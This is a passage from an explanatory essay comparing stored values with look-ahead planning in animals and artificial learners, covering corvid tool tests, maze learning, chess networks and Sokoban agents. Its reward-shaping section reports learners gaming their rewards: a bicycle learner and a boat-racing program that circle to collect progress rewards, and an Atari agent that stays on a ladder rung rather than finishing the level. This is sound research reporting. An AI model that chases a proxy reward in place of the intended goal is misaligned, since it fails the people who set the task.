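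Lind leaves food-storing birds out of his simulation because they probably have inherited specialisations for the task, and because his model doesn't include hunger or other changing needs. In 2023, Johanni Brea, Nicola Clayton and Wulfram Gerstner built a model that includes hunger and a memory of what the bird stored, where and when. The model learns from reward without imagining the future, and it reproduced the results of 28 experiments with food-storing birds. This shows that the results don't require foresight, though the model's memory gives it much more information than a single value for each cue.

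### How to separate the two explanations

Scientific American reports two suggestions from Taylor and Redshaw for improving the raven test. One is to offer the birds a second useful tool, as Boeckle and colleagues later did with crows. The other is to destroy the box while the bird watches. A bird that has learned only to value the stone should still take it, while a bird that is planning should see that the stone is now useless and take the kibble.

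An experiment could combine these ideas by first having a crow use a stone on one box and a hook on another equally often, for the same food. The crow then watches an experimenter fill both boxes and carry one away. A few minutes later, it chooses between the stone and the hook. A crow that is planning should take the tool for the remaining box. Both tools have the same stored value and the crow has just seen both boxes, so neither factor should favour that tool. The crow should see the removed box last, so that if a fresh memory of a box simply prompts it to take the matching tool, it will take the wrong one. Only the first choice should count, because the crow could learn the rule from the results of later trials.

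Adams and Dickinson's method could also be adapted for ravens. The stone and the token would earn different foods, and the experimenters would put the ravens off one food before offering them both objects. Feeding the birds until they were full would not be enough if the delay was long, because they might be hungry again by the time they could use their choice. Pairing the food with illness would have a more lasting effect. If, on their first choice, the ravens avoided the object that earned that food, they would have to know which food each object earned, because a stored value for each object couldn't explain the choice.

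A planning test modelled on Tolman and Honzik's experiment could use tools that have no history with food. A raven could learn through play that a stone opens one empty box and a stick opens another. It would then see food go into one of the boxes and have to choose a tool to save for later. Neither tool would have yielded food before, so a raven that reliably saved the right one would be using what it knew about the boxes.

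## Stored values and look-ahead in artificial learning systems

Researchers can decide what an artificial system stores or examine the inside of a trained network, whereas they can't directly read the value a raven has attached to a stone. Artificial systems therefore make it easier to see how much planning stored values can replace, and what disadvantages this has.

### When the best next step is enough

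In theory, stored values can replace planning completely. Suppose every state carries its correct long-run value, meaning the most reward a learner could collect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. These values satisfy a version of Bellman's condition that uses the best action in place of an average:

v\*(S) = the largest value, over all actions, of [r + γ v\*(S′)]

Here r is the reward an action brings, S′ is the state it leads to, and γ is the discount factor. If the outcome depends on chance, the bracketed term becomes an average over the possible outcomes.

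A learner that always takes the action with the largest bracketed value does as well as possible. Each action leaves it in a state from which it can still collect everything it could have collected from the previous state, apart from any reward it has just received. Because the stored values already account for later rewards, the learner loses nothing by looking only one step ahead.

The learner still needs to know which state each action leads to, unless it stores a value for each action, as the chaining model does.

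But the argument requires correct values, which are hard to get. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, far too many for a computer to work out a correct value for each. Real learners estimate values from experience, and these estimates can be badly wrong if the world has since changed.

### A maze in which a door closes

A maze has two routes from the start to some food. The left route takes four moves, through squares L1, L2 and L3. The right route takes six, through R1 to R5. The food is worth 10 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, so the correct values are 10 for L3, 9 for L2 and 8.1 for L1. On the right, R5 is worth 10 and R1 is worth 6.56. A learner that compares only the values of L1 and R1 goes left, and so does one that plans the whole route.

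Now the experimenter closes a door between L3 and the food, and ends the trip whenever the learner reaches the door. A planner that sees the door close turns right on its next trip, while one that doesn't see it wastes one trip before it corrects its map and turns right.

The learner with stored values has to unlearn the left route from the far end. With temporal-difference learning and a learning rate of 0.5, its values change like this:

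| Failed trips | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| 1 | 8.1 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 6.75 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 7.09 | 4.5 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 5.57 | 2.81 | 0.63 |

L1 drops below R1's 6.56 only after the fourth failed trip, so the learner first turns right on the fifth. It would waste more trips on a longer route, because the drop in value moves back only one square per trip.

Moving the food causes the same trouble. If the experimenter leaves the door open but moves the food to R2, a planner that sees this goes right at once. The other learner goes left four more times and finds nothing before it tries the right and finds the food.

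In return, the learner with stored values does less computation, because it only compares two numbers while the planner follows both routes to the end. The difference is small in this maze, but a maze with two choices at each of twenty junctions has over a million routes for the planner to follow.

Rats seem to go back to planning when the rules of a familiar task change. *Navigation through the complex world* (Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues, 2023) reviews experiments in which rats run up a central track and turn left or right for food. The rule may be to go left, to go right or to alternate, and it changes without warning. Rats that know the current rule run almost the same path every time. After a change, they hesitate at the junction again, turning one way and then the other, until they have learned the new rule.

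### Practising on a model

A learner can also use a model to correct its stored values between real moves. Sutton tested such a design, called Dyna, in the 1990 conference paper *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*. After each real move, Dyna records where the action led and what reward it brought. It then simulates further moves, looks up their results in its records, and updates its values by the same temporal-difference rule it uses for real moves. When it has to act, it uses its stored values without looking ahead.

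Sutton's main test was a six-by-nine grid maze with a reward only at the goal. Without imagined moves, the program learned one more step of the route on each trip, so halfway through the second trip it had learned only the last step. With 100 imagined moves for each real one, it had learned most of the route by the same point, and it usually found the best path by its fourth trip. Each imagined move covers only one step, but Sutton points out that enough of them give the same result as a search of any depth.

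In the two-route maze, Dyna could make one unsuccessful trip to the closed door and simulate the other three. It adapted less easily in Sutton's own tests with changing mazes. He let three versions of Dyna learn a short path for 1,000 moves, then blocked it and opened a longer one. All three made ten simulated moves for each real one. Two took about 800 moves to find the new path reliably, and the third got almost no further reward in the 2,000 moves that Sutton recorded. So a model helps only if the learner uses it enough, and in a way that changes the learner's actions.

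A second test opened a shortcut and left the old path as it was. Only one version found the shortcut. It added a bonus to actions it hadn't tried for a long time, which made it recheck places where its model had a wall. The others kept to the old path, presumably because their models still had a wall where the shortcut was. A planner with an out-of-date model can therefore be just as stuck as a learner with out-of-date values. However, the version with the bonus earned slightly less reward while nothing was changing.

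### Storing part of the answer

Some designs store more than a value but less than a full model. One is the successor representation, which records how soon and how often each state usually leads to every other state. The learner keeps rewards separately and combines the two when it needs a value:

v(S) = Σ M(S, S′) × R(S′)

M(S, S′) is the expected number of future visits to S′ after S, with later visits counting for less, and R(S′) is the reward there. In the two-route maze, before anything changes, M for L1 and the food square is 0.81 and the reward is 10, so multiplying them gives L1 a value of 8.1, as before. If the learner stops wanting the food, R drops to zero and so does the value of L1, without another trip through the maze. But if the door closes, M is wrong, and the learner has to correct it through experience. Mugan and colleagues describe the same pattern more generally, noting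 that this design adapts quickly to changes in reward but slowly to changes in the available paths.

A learner can also store whole chains of actions and plan only over the points where the chains meet, called subgoals. Mugan and colleagues give the example of travelling to a conference. The traveller first decides whether to fly or drive, then chooses an airline, then works out how to get to the airport, without planning every footstep. Planning with subgoals can take much less computation. If a task has ten steps with three options at each, a full search covers 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences. With a known subgoal after the fifth step, the planner can search the two halves separately, which covers only 243 + 243 = 486 sequences.

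The planner first needs a good subgoal. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, describe two ways to find one. A learner that has often succeeded after reaching a state can store a value for aiming at that state, much as an animal comes to value a cue. It can also use its model to work out that a state would be useful, even if it has never reached it.

Subgoals also make a learner less flexible, because a stored chain may stop being the best way to get from one subgoal to the next. People can be slow to drop a goal even when they know another is nearer. Molinaro and Collins describe a study in which people had to reach either of two equally distant targets on a grid as fast as possible. A disruption that looked accidental then moved them closer to the target they hadn't chosen. Most carried on towards their original target.

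The rats on the central track could help show which of these designs is closer to what brains do. The first part of the track leads to the junction whatever the rule. Mugan and colleagues predict that a rat using a successor representation would run that part the same way under every rule, while a rat using stored chains would take a slightly different path for each.

### Chess with and without search

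Chess has too many positions to store a value for each, so programs have to estimate the values of positions they have never encountered. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, does this with a neural network. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes the network's two outputs, a policy that gives each legal move a probability and a value that predicts the result of the game. The program searches ahead, using the policy to decide which moves to explore and the value to evaluate the positions it reaches.

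Leela learns by playing against itself. The policy learns to match how often the search visited each move, and the value learns to match the result of the game. The search therefore improves the stored knowledge, which makes the next search better.

AlphaZero plays much better with search than its network does alone, because looking further ahead corrects some of the errors in the network's estimates. But a network alone can now play very well, as Google DeepMind showed in 2024 with one that has 270 million parameters. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) attributes that network's strength to learning a value function. The network scores the position after each legal move and picks the move with the best score, which is the one-step rule from the theory with estimated values in place of correct ones.

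How strong such networks are depends on who they play. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, note that the DeepMind network was rated 2895 against people in fast online games but only 2299 in a tournament against other programs. They prefer to call these networks masters instead of grandmasters, since nobody has tested them in slow games, where people have time to think. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines one of Leela's networks. Playing without search, that network won all five games against a player rated above 2100, but five games against one person are not much evidence.

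The DeepMind network also does badly when the setting changes. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) rates it at 2750 in ordinary chess but closer to amateur level in Chess960, where the back-row pieces start in a shuffled order. The pieces still move as usual, so a player that relied more on looking ahead would presumably lose less strength.

These networks learned by imitating stronger programs that search, so they don't show that a learner can do without planning altogether. Miłosz and colleagues tried to take a network beyond imitation by training it on games it played against itself without searching. They started with Chessformer, the strongest of Leela's released networks. After about 2,000 training steps, it solved 94.9% of 100,000 puzzles, up from 93.9%, and found 81% of forced mates in four moves, up from 77%. Its playing strength stayed the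 same or rose slightly.

Another version, trained only on puzzles, improved the most at puzzles but lost about 260 rating points, so it would be expected to score about 18% against the original. Values also have to be good in quiet positions, and puzzles teach little about those.

Better networks also help programs that search. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new network design added over 100 points to Leela's rating with search, enough to score about 64% against the older version. Leela went on to beat Stockfish, usually the strongest program, in major computer tournaments. Search is much less useful for predicting what people will play. An earlier network listed in the paper predicted human moves correctly 55.7% of the time without search and 55.9% with it.

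"Without search" may also be a misleading description, because a network that only outputs a move may do some looking ahead while computing it. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues found evidence that one of Leela's networks represents good future moves while computing the current one. Miłosz and colleagues describe later research in which the middle layers of a Leela network often found the winning move, but the final layers replaced it with a safer one. In Miłosz and colleagues' own tests, the right move was the network's second choice in 71% of the puzzles it failed.

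### Plans in an agent trained without a model

The clearest evidence of this comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can trap a box in a corner and make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that played on an eight-by-eight board with four boxes. It had learned from reward over 250 million moves, without being given a model of the game or a search procedure. Its network processed the board three times before each move, carrying its memory from one pass to the next.

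Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result guide what it does. To find plans, they recorded the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square of the board and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Either record could also be "never".

They then trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict these facts from the 32 numbers each layer of the network held for the square. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. Each probe had just 160 adjustable numbers, too few to compute a route, so the network must already have contained most of the answer.

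Together, the predictions across the board formed routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, both forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Sometimes a short route appeared first, and a longer one replaced it when the short one turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves before it started, its predictions improved as it repeatedly processed the board. During training, the agent began to benefit from this extra time at about the time the probes could first read its plans well.

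To test whether the agent used these plans, the researchers changed them. They built levels with a short path, which the agent would normally take, and a long one. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short path, and a pattern pointing the other way at the start of the long one. The agent now solved the level by the long path in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they changed, compared with about 30% after random changes of a similar size. In other levels they tried to make the agent push a box the long way round, and succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% with random changes.

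This is strong evidence that the plans guide what the agent does. The evidence that it *evaluates* them is weaker because it comes mostly from individual examples. The design also makes planning easier to learn, since each part of the network's memory corresponds to a square on the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in any environment. The plans also have limited reach. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a Sokoban network whose plan faded on a 40-by-40 board and could not extend beyond 10 to 15 squares.

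Knowing how a system learned is not enough to know how it chooses actions. Researchers call the Sokoban agent model-free because of how they built and trained it, but it learned to predict where its actions would lead. It even formed new plans in levels where walls appeared or disappeared, as a planner would in the two-route maze. Dyna, by contrast, has an explicit model but acts on stored values.

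This matters for the argument about apes and ravens. Lind's simulated animals can't look ahead because they store only a table of numbers, but a brain that learned from the same rewards might develop some ability to look ahead, as the Sokoban network did. Even if dopamine does carry a temporal-difference error, that wouldn't show that animals act without considering consequences. However, the Sokoban agent had only ever had one goal, and its success with moving walls doesn't show that it would adjust if the goal changed, as the thirsty rats had to when they chose the action for sugar solution.

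### Does wanting the means save computation?

Rigoli thinks animals may have evolved to want means for their own sake because this spares them some planning. In the ten-step task, for example, someone who wanted the subgoal in itself could stop searching after the first 243 sequences.

This idea fits a prediction from Rigoli's earlier work that a cue should become more valuable if it has led to reward in several settings. For example, money should be worth more to someone who has spent it in many towns than to someone who has spent it in a single market. That makes sense for a shortcut, since a cue that works in only one place is a poor guide elsewhere. Nobody has yet tested the prediction systematically.

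The saving comes from stopping the calculation early, though, and an agent can do that without wanting the subgoal for itself. Leela stops its search at some position and uses the network's estimate instead of calculating the rest of the game. Within the calculation, that estimate works much like a reward, but it represents only the likely result. People seem able to do the same. Molinaro and Collins report that people can value and learn from a neutral outcome they have never seen before as soon as it fits their current goal, even with no history of reward. They can presumably stop valuing it when the goal changes.

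Treating a means as an extra end can also distort a plan. Suppose a rat can get the same food directly or by a slightly longer route past a light that it values because the light predicts food. If the rat adds the light's value to the food's, it counts the food twice and may take the longer route. Leela avoids this by using its estimate only where it stops looking ahead. If Rigoli is right that the stored value becomes part of what an animal seeks, he needs to explain how the animal avoids counting the same reward twice, or show that it does count it twice.

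Rigoli answers the objection that stored values can't, by definition, be part of the reward function. He thinks this definition is too strict, because anyone who accepts that we can learn new ends must also accept that learned values can somehow become ends. That is a fair reply to an argument from definition, but whether brains turn learned values into ends remains an empirical question. The computational argument can't settle it, because ordinary stored values would save just as much computation.

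### Long plans and immediate rewards

A related view is that people carry out long plans because each step feels good when they take it. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, gives the example of an eighteen-year-old who takes a chemistry class to become a doctor fifteen years later. The student has never been a doctor, so the class cannot have gained its value from past rewards of being one. Byrnes thinks the immediate appeal of such a step almost always comes from other people's approval, real or imagined.

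Byrnes, who works on AI safety, proposes that the brain produces a reward when someone we care about seems pleased with us, and also when we imagine that they are. A person saving for a car may therefore enjoy saving, because they feel proud of it and tell their friends how it is going. Byrnes uses this to explain why people rarely behave like an agent that cares only about distant results. He expects future AI systems to lack such a reward unless someone builds it in.

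This differs from secondary reinforcement because Byrnes treats approval as a primary reward, so the student's pride can be reinforcing without being linked to a later salary. That could explain why people keep going for years, whereas a cue in the laboratory soon loses its effect without food. But his evidence consists of everyday examples, and other explanations are possible. Molinaro and Collins also discuss someone who wants to become a doctor, and suggest that the person might expect a good salary or be copying others who have chosen the same career.

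A more radical version holds that long-term planning is a collection of habits that people pick up from each other. For example, many school leavers look at universities because that is what people around them do at that age. This is probably true of much of what looks like planning, but it doesn't easily explain how someone alone with a pack of cards and the rules of solitaire gets better at the game, or how a person works back from a visa deadline to when they must graduate.

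Approval may explain why the student is willing to work, but not why they chose chemistry over history. To make that choice, they had to know what medical schools require. If they feel proud of the class because it brings them closer to being a doctor, the pride depends on the plan too. One could test this with students who learn privately that chemistry no longer counts towards medical school, while their friends still admire them for taking it. If only approval motivated them, they should stay in the class. If they soon switch to a subject that does count, they were also thinking about where the class would lead.

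## When the means is pursued at the expense of the end

A rat that values both food and a light that predicts it might take a slightly longer route to its meal. Some animals do much worse, spending so long on the thing that leads to food that they go hungry.

### Raccoons and pigs with coins

Keller and Marian Breland trained animals for fairs, zoos, shops and television. By 1961 they had worked with more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes cases in which training that had gone well began to fail.

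A raccoon had to drop coins into a metal box to get food. He easily learned to pick up a single coin. When the Brelands introduced the box, he rubbed the coin against the inside, pulled it out and clutched it for several seconds before letting go. They then required two coins, and he spent seconds or even minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing got worse with time, even though it brought no food.

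Pigs had to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five for each serving of food. At first they did this quickly. After some weeks or months they began to drop each coin on the way, push it along with their snouts and toss it in the air. One pig eventually took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and didn't get enough food. Making the pigs hungrier made the problem worse.

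Secondary reinforcement explains part of this. The coins came before food, so they should have gained value, and the pigs kept running eagerly to fetch each one. But a coin's value alone would not make an animal keep it. In the chaining model, depositing a token leads to food, while keeping it leads only to more time with the token. If food is worth 2 and each step without food subtracts 0.2, the value of depositing approaches 2 and the value of keeping can't exceed about 1.8.

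Enquist and colleagues made a simulated raccoon misbehave by giving it an inborn bias towards keeping the token. They set β, which controls how strongly an action's value affects choice, to 3 for keeping the token and 1 for everything else. With the values above, the odds of keeping the token over depositing it are e^(3 × 1.8 − 1 × 2), or about 30 to 1. If β were 1 for both, the odds would be slightly below even. Because β multiplies an action's value, the bias has no effect until keeping the token has gained some value. The simulated raccoon therefore learned the task first and began to hold on to the token later, as the real one did.

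The simulation explains the timing well, but not why the raccoon rubbed its coins and the pigs rooted theirs. The Brelands attributed these actions to instinct and called the change "instinctive drift". Raccoons rub and wash their food, which may help to remove the shell of a crayfish, and pigs root for theirs. The Brelands had seen something similar in chickens that earned food by making a toy bat hit a ball. When the trainers removed the cage to take photographs, the chickens chased the ball and pecked at it. The chickens had never been able to reach the ball before, so no past reward for chasing it could explain this.

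Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) point out that in these cases, behaviour closely linked to food began to appear before the food, in response to objects that had once been neutral. They compare this to Pavlovian conditioning, and it looks a lot like sign-tracking. On this view, an animal learns which object goes with food and then treats that object the way its species treats food. This explains the rubbing and rooting better than secondary reinforcement does, because secondary reinforcement strengthens actions that produce the coin, and a raccoon that already has the coin doesn't get it again by rubbing it.

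The Brelands were reporting on their business, though, and had no comparison animals. An experimenter could give one group of raccoons coins before each meal and another group coins at unrelated times, without requiring either group to do anything. If the Pavlovian explanation is right, the first group should rub their coins more.

### Working for a distant drug

Cues paired with a drug can keep an animal working through a long wait for the drug. *Incentive Cocaine‐Seeking Habits and Their Compulsive Manifestation*, a 2025 study of rats, used a second-order schedule in which a rat got cocaine only by pressing a lever after fifteen minutes had passed. Until then, every tenth press produced a cue that had accompanied the drug.

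*Neural and psychological mechanisms underlying compulsive drug seeking habits and drug memories* (Everitt, 2014) reviews research in which rats worked for cocaine that was delayed by fifteen minutes to an hour. Rats with damage to the basolateral amygdala or the accumbens core were much worse at learning to work for cocaine under these delays, but the same damage did not impair cocaine taking when the drug came straight after a simple response. Both regions contribute to secondary reinforcement, so this is good evidence that the cues helped the rats keep working.

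The cues work normally here, since the rat eventually gets its cocaine. *Nicotine enhances the ability of cues to control behavior* describes mice working for sugar on a similar schedule. A cue becomes a problem when the drug no longer comes, or when a person is trying to quit. Samaha and colleagues mention people who compulsively inject themselves with a needle that contains no drug. Their own rats had lost interest in the cocaine light after thirty days, but the researchers cite an earlier experiment in which rats worked for such a cue for more than two months without further cocaine.

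Everitt argues that drug seeking begins as an action aimed at the drug and gradually becomes a habit triggered by cues. If so, a rat with long training may press without wanting either the cue or the drug. Devaluing the drug could test this, but the method works badly with intravenous cocaine. Illness doesn't easily put rats off something they haven't swallowed, and rats that have already had a lot of cocaine are so stimulated that their pressing is hard to interpret. The best behavioural evidence is that when rats drink cocaine or alcohol, their drug seeking becomes resistant to devaluation sooner than food seeking does.

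### A bicycle that went in circles

Programmers can cause a similar problem when they choose rewards for an artificial learner. A program rewarded only for reaching a distant goal may take a very long time to find it, so programmers often add smaller rewards for progress, which is called reward shaping.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded the program for moving closer to the goal, and it learned to ride in circles. If a program is rewarded for approaching the goal and not penalized for moving away, it can collect rewards on every lap without ever reaching the goal.

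OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes a program that did much the same in a boat-racing game. It got rewards for hitting targets along the course, so it went in circles hitting the same ones without finishing the race.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to reward progress safely. The programmer first gives each state a score, P, which might be higher for states closer to the goal. Whenever the learner moves from state s to state s′, it gets this amount in addition to any ordinary reward:

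gP(s′) − P(s)

Here g is the discount factor, written γ in the earlier formulas. Suppose g is 1 and a cyclist rides in a loop through places A, B and C, which have scores of 0, 3 and 5.

| Move | Added reward | If only approach paid |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 3 − 0 = 3 | 3 |
| B to C | 5 − 3 = 2 | 2 |
| C to A | 0 − 5 = −5 | 0 |
| Whole lap | 0 | 5 |

The cyclist gains each place's score on arriving and loses it on leaving, so a full lap earns nothing extra. Every route from A to a goal with a score of 10 earns the same extra 10, so the best route is the same as it was without the additions.

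The additions also cancel if later rewards count for less. With g at 0.9, the additions for the three moves are 2.7, 1.5 and −5, and their discounted total is 2.7 + 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.81 × 5 = 0.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling them all, can make a worse policy look best unless the programmer knows more about the environment.

The formula closely resembles the temporal-difference error, with P in place of the learned value. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that the added rewards have the same effect as starting the learner's stored values at P. Suppose a learner moves from a state with a score of 2 to one with a score of 5, with g at 1 and no ordinary reward. If its stored values start at zero and it gets the added reward, its error is 3. If its stored values start at 2 and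 5 and it gets no added reward, its error is 5 − 2, which is also 3. The two learners keep making the same corrections, and they choose in the same way under most of the usual rules. Safe shaping therefore gives the learner a first guess about how useful each state is, which experience can then correct.

A bad guess can still waste a lot of time. Wiewiora notes that a learner may take exponentially long to find the goal if its stored values start too low. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a 2023 study of a running humanoid robot, reports that most successful work in robotics has used simpler added rewards that lack the safe formula's guarantee.

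### A small reward for the wrong thing

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how easily a reward can go wrong. In its example, a learner moves between three states. The common state gives no reward, and the learner's attempts to leave it succeed only occasionally. When an attempt succeeds, the learner reaches the instrumental goal, which gives a reward of −1 for every step it spends there. From there it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward and sends it back to the common state.

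Suppose the large reward is 100 and the chance of leaving the common state is 1% per step. A learner that always tries to move on spends about 100 steps in the common state and one in each of the others. It earns 99 every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step, the best possible result. A learner that stays at the instrumental goal forever earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

Now suppose the programmer's reward is 97% true reward and 3% value. Here, a state's value is how much more reward the best policy earns in the long run starting from that state than from the common state.

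| State | True reward | Value | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.1 | 1.94 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.0 | 99.97 |

Under the mixed reward, the terminal goal still looks about fifty times as good as the instrumental one. But a learner that keeps moving on gets a mixed reward of about 1 per step, while one that stays at the instrumental goal gets 1.94. The learner therefore stays there and gets the worst possible true reward. In this example, a mixture with just over 2% value is enough to cause this.

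Marklund and colleagues show that even a tiny share of value has this effect if the final reward is large enough and the learner leaves the common state rarely enough. In an extended version, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove that a 10% share has this effect if the final reward is above 900 and the chance of leaving is below one in thirty.

The result depends on two features of the environment. The end must give a large reward but be impossible to reach often, and the means must have high value but give little reward itself and be easy to stay at or return to. If the learner could leave the common state at once, it could collect a reward of 100 every third step, and a small reward for the means would not lead it to stay. Marklund and colleagues proved the result only for their three-state example, and they expect their exact definition of mixing to be too strict for most real cases.

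Ng and colleagues' formula avoids this problem by adding a reward when the learner reaches the instrumental goal and subtracting it when the learner leaves. With g at 1, a learner that stays there gets P − P, or zero, from the formula and still incurs the penalty for being there.

A mixed reward can also arise unintentionally. Many AI systems learn what to aim for from people's choices, and people often choose things for what they lead to. Someone who dislikes vegetables may still pick them over ice cream to be healthy. Marklund and colleagues consider a system that learns from people's choices between single steps, under the assumption that people care only about the immediate result. If people actually choose according to long-run value, the system learns that value as if it were the reward. In the three-state example, with a 1% chance of leaving the common state, this error produces the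 worst possible behaviour whenever the final reward is more than about 1.01.

Their best real example comes from a 2018 study of programs that learned rewards from human feedback on Atari games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to cross a ladder to get a key. The program had learned a high reward for climbing the ladder, and it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Completing the level would have ended the game, so the program could reach that goal at most once but collect the ladder reward repeatedly. One game can't show how common the problem is, but the behaviour fits the theory closely.

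### When a cue's value corrects itself

A cue's learned value shrinks each time the cue comes without the reward. By contrast, a fixed reward of 0.5 for hearing a food dispenser's noise would still be 0.5 after a thousand visits to an empty tray, so the rat would have a reason to keep pressing however hungry it got.

A learner with only stored values can also come to abandon the instrumental goal. Suppose it values the goal state at 10 and receives a penalty of 1 for each step it stays there. Because the next state is the same as the current one, its error is −1 + 10 − 10, or −1, and the state loses some of its value at every step. If there were no penalty for waiting and later rewards counted in full, the error would be zero, so the state would keep its value and the learner could wait there forever.

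Extinction also requires the animal to experience the cue without the reward. *The Winding Road to Relapse* describes a common procedure in which rats stop pressing a lever because it no longer produces the drug or its cue. When pressing produces the cue again, still without the drug, they resume. They had learned that pressing was useless but had never experienced the cue without the drug. The same gap in experience may explain why rats keep working for a cue after the food paired with it has lost its appeal. Everitt adds that a drug cue's power to trigger relapse can even grow during abstinence.

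Extinction can't correct the behaviour if the reward still follows the cue. The pig's coins did lead to food whenever it delivered enough of them, so their learned value was accurate, and the problem was what the pig did with them. Pigeons that give up food for informative cues are in a similar position, because food does follow the good cue.

Rigoli proposes that a cue's stored value becomes part of what an animal seeks. If that value then stayed fixed, animals could get stuck as Marklund and colleagues' learner did. Skinner's rats eventually gave up on the empty dispenser, which suggests that experience keeps correcting the value. An acquired desire that had become independent of its original reward, as Allport thought the sailor's love of the sea had, would not be corrected in this way.

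Marklund and colleagues note that evolved reward functions often include means as well as ends, because this speeds up learning. Food and play seem to be innately rewarding, although they contribute only indirectly to an animal's reproductive success. Sex is a more direct means to reproduction, but people still want it when they use contraception to prevent pregnancy.
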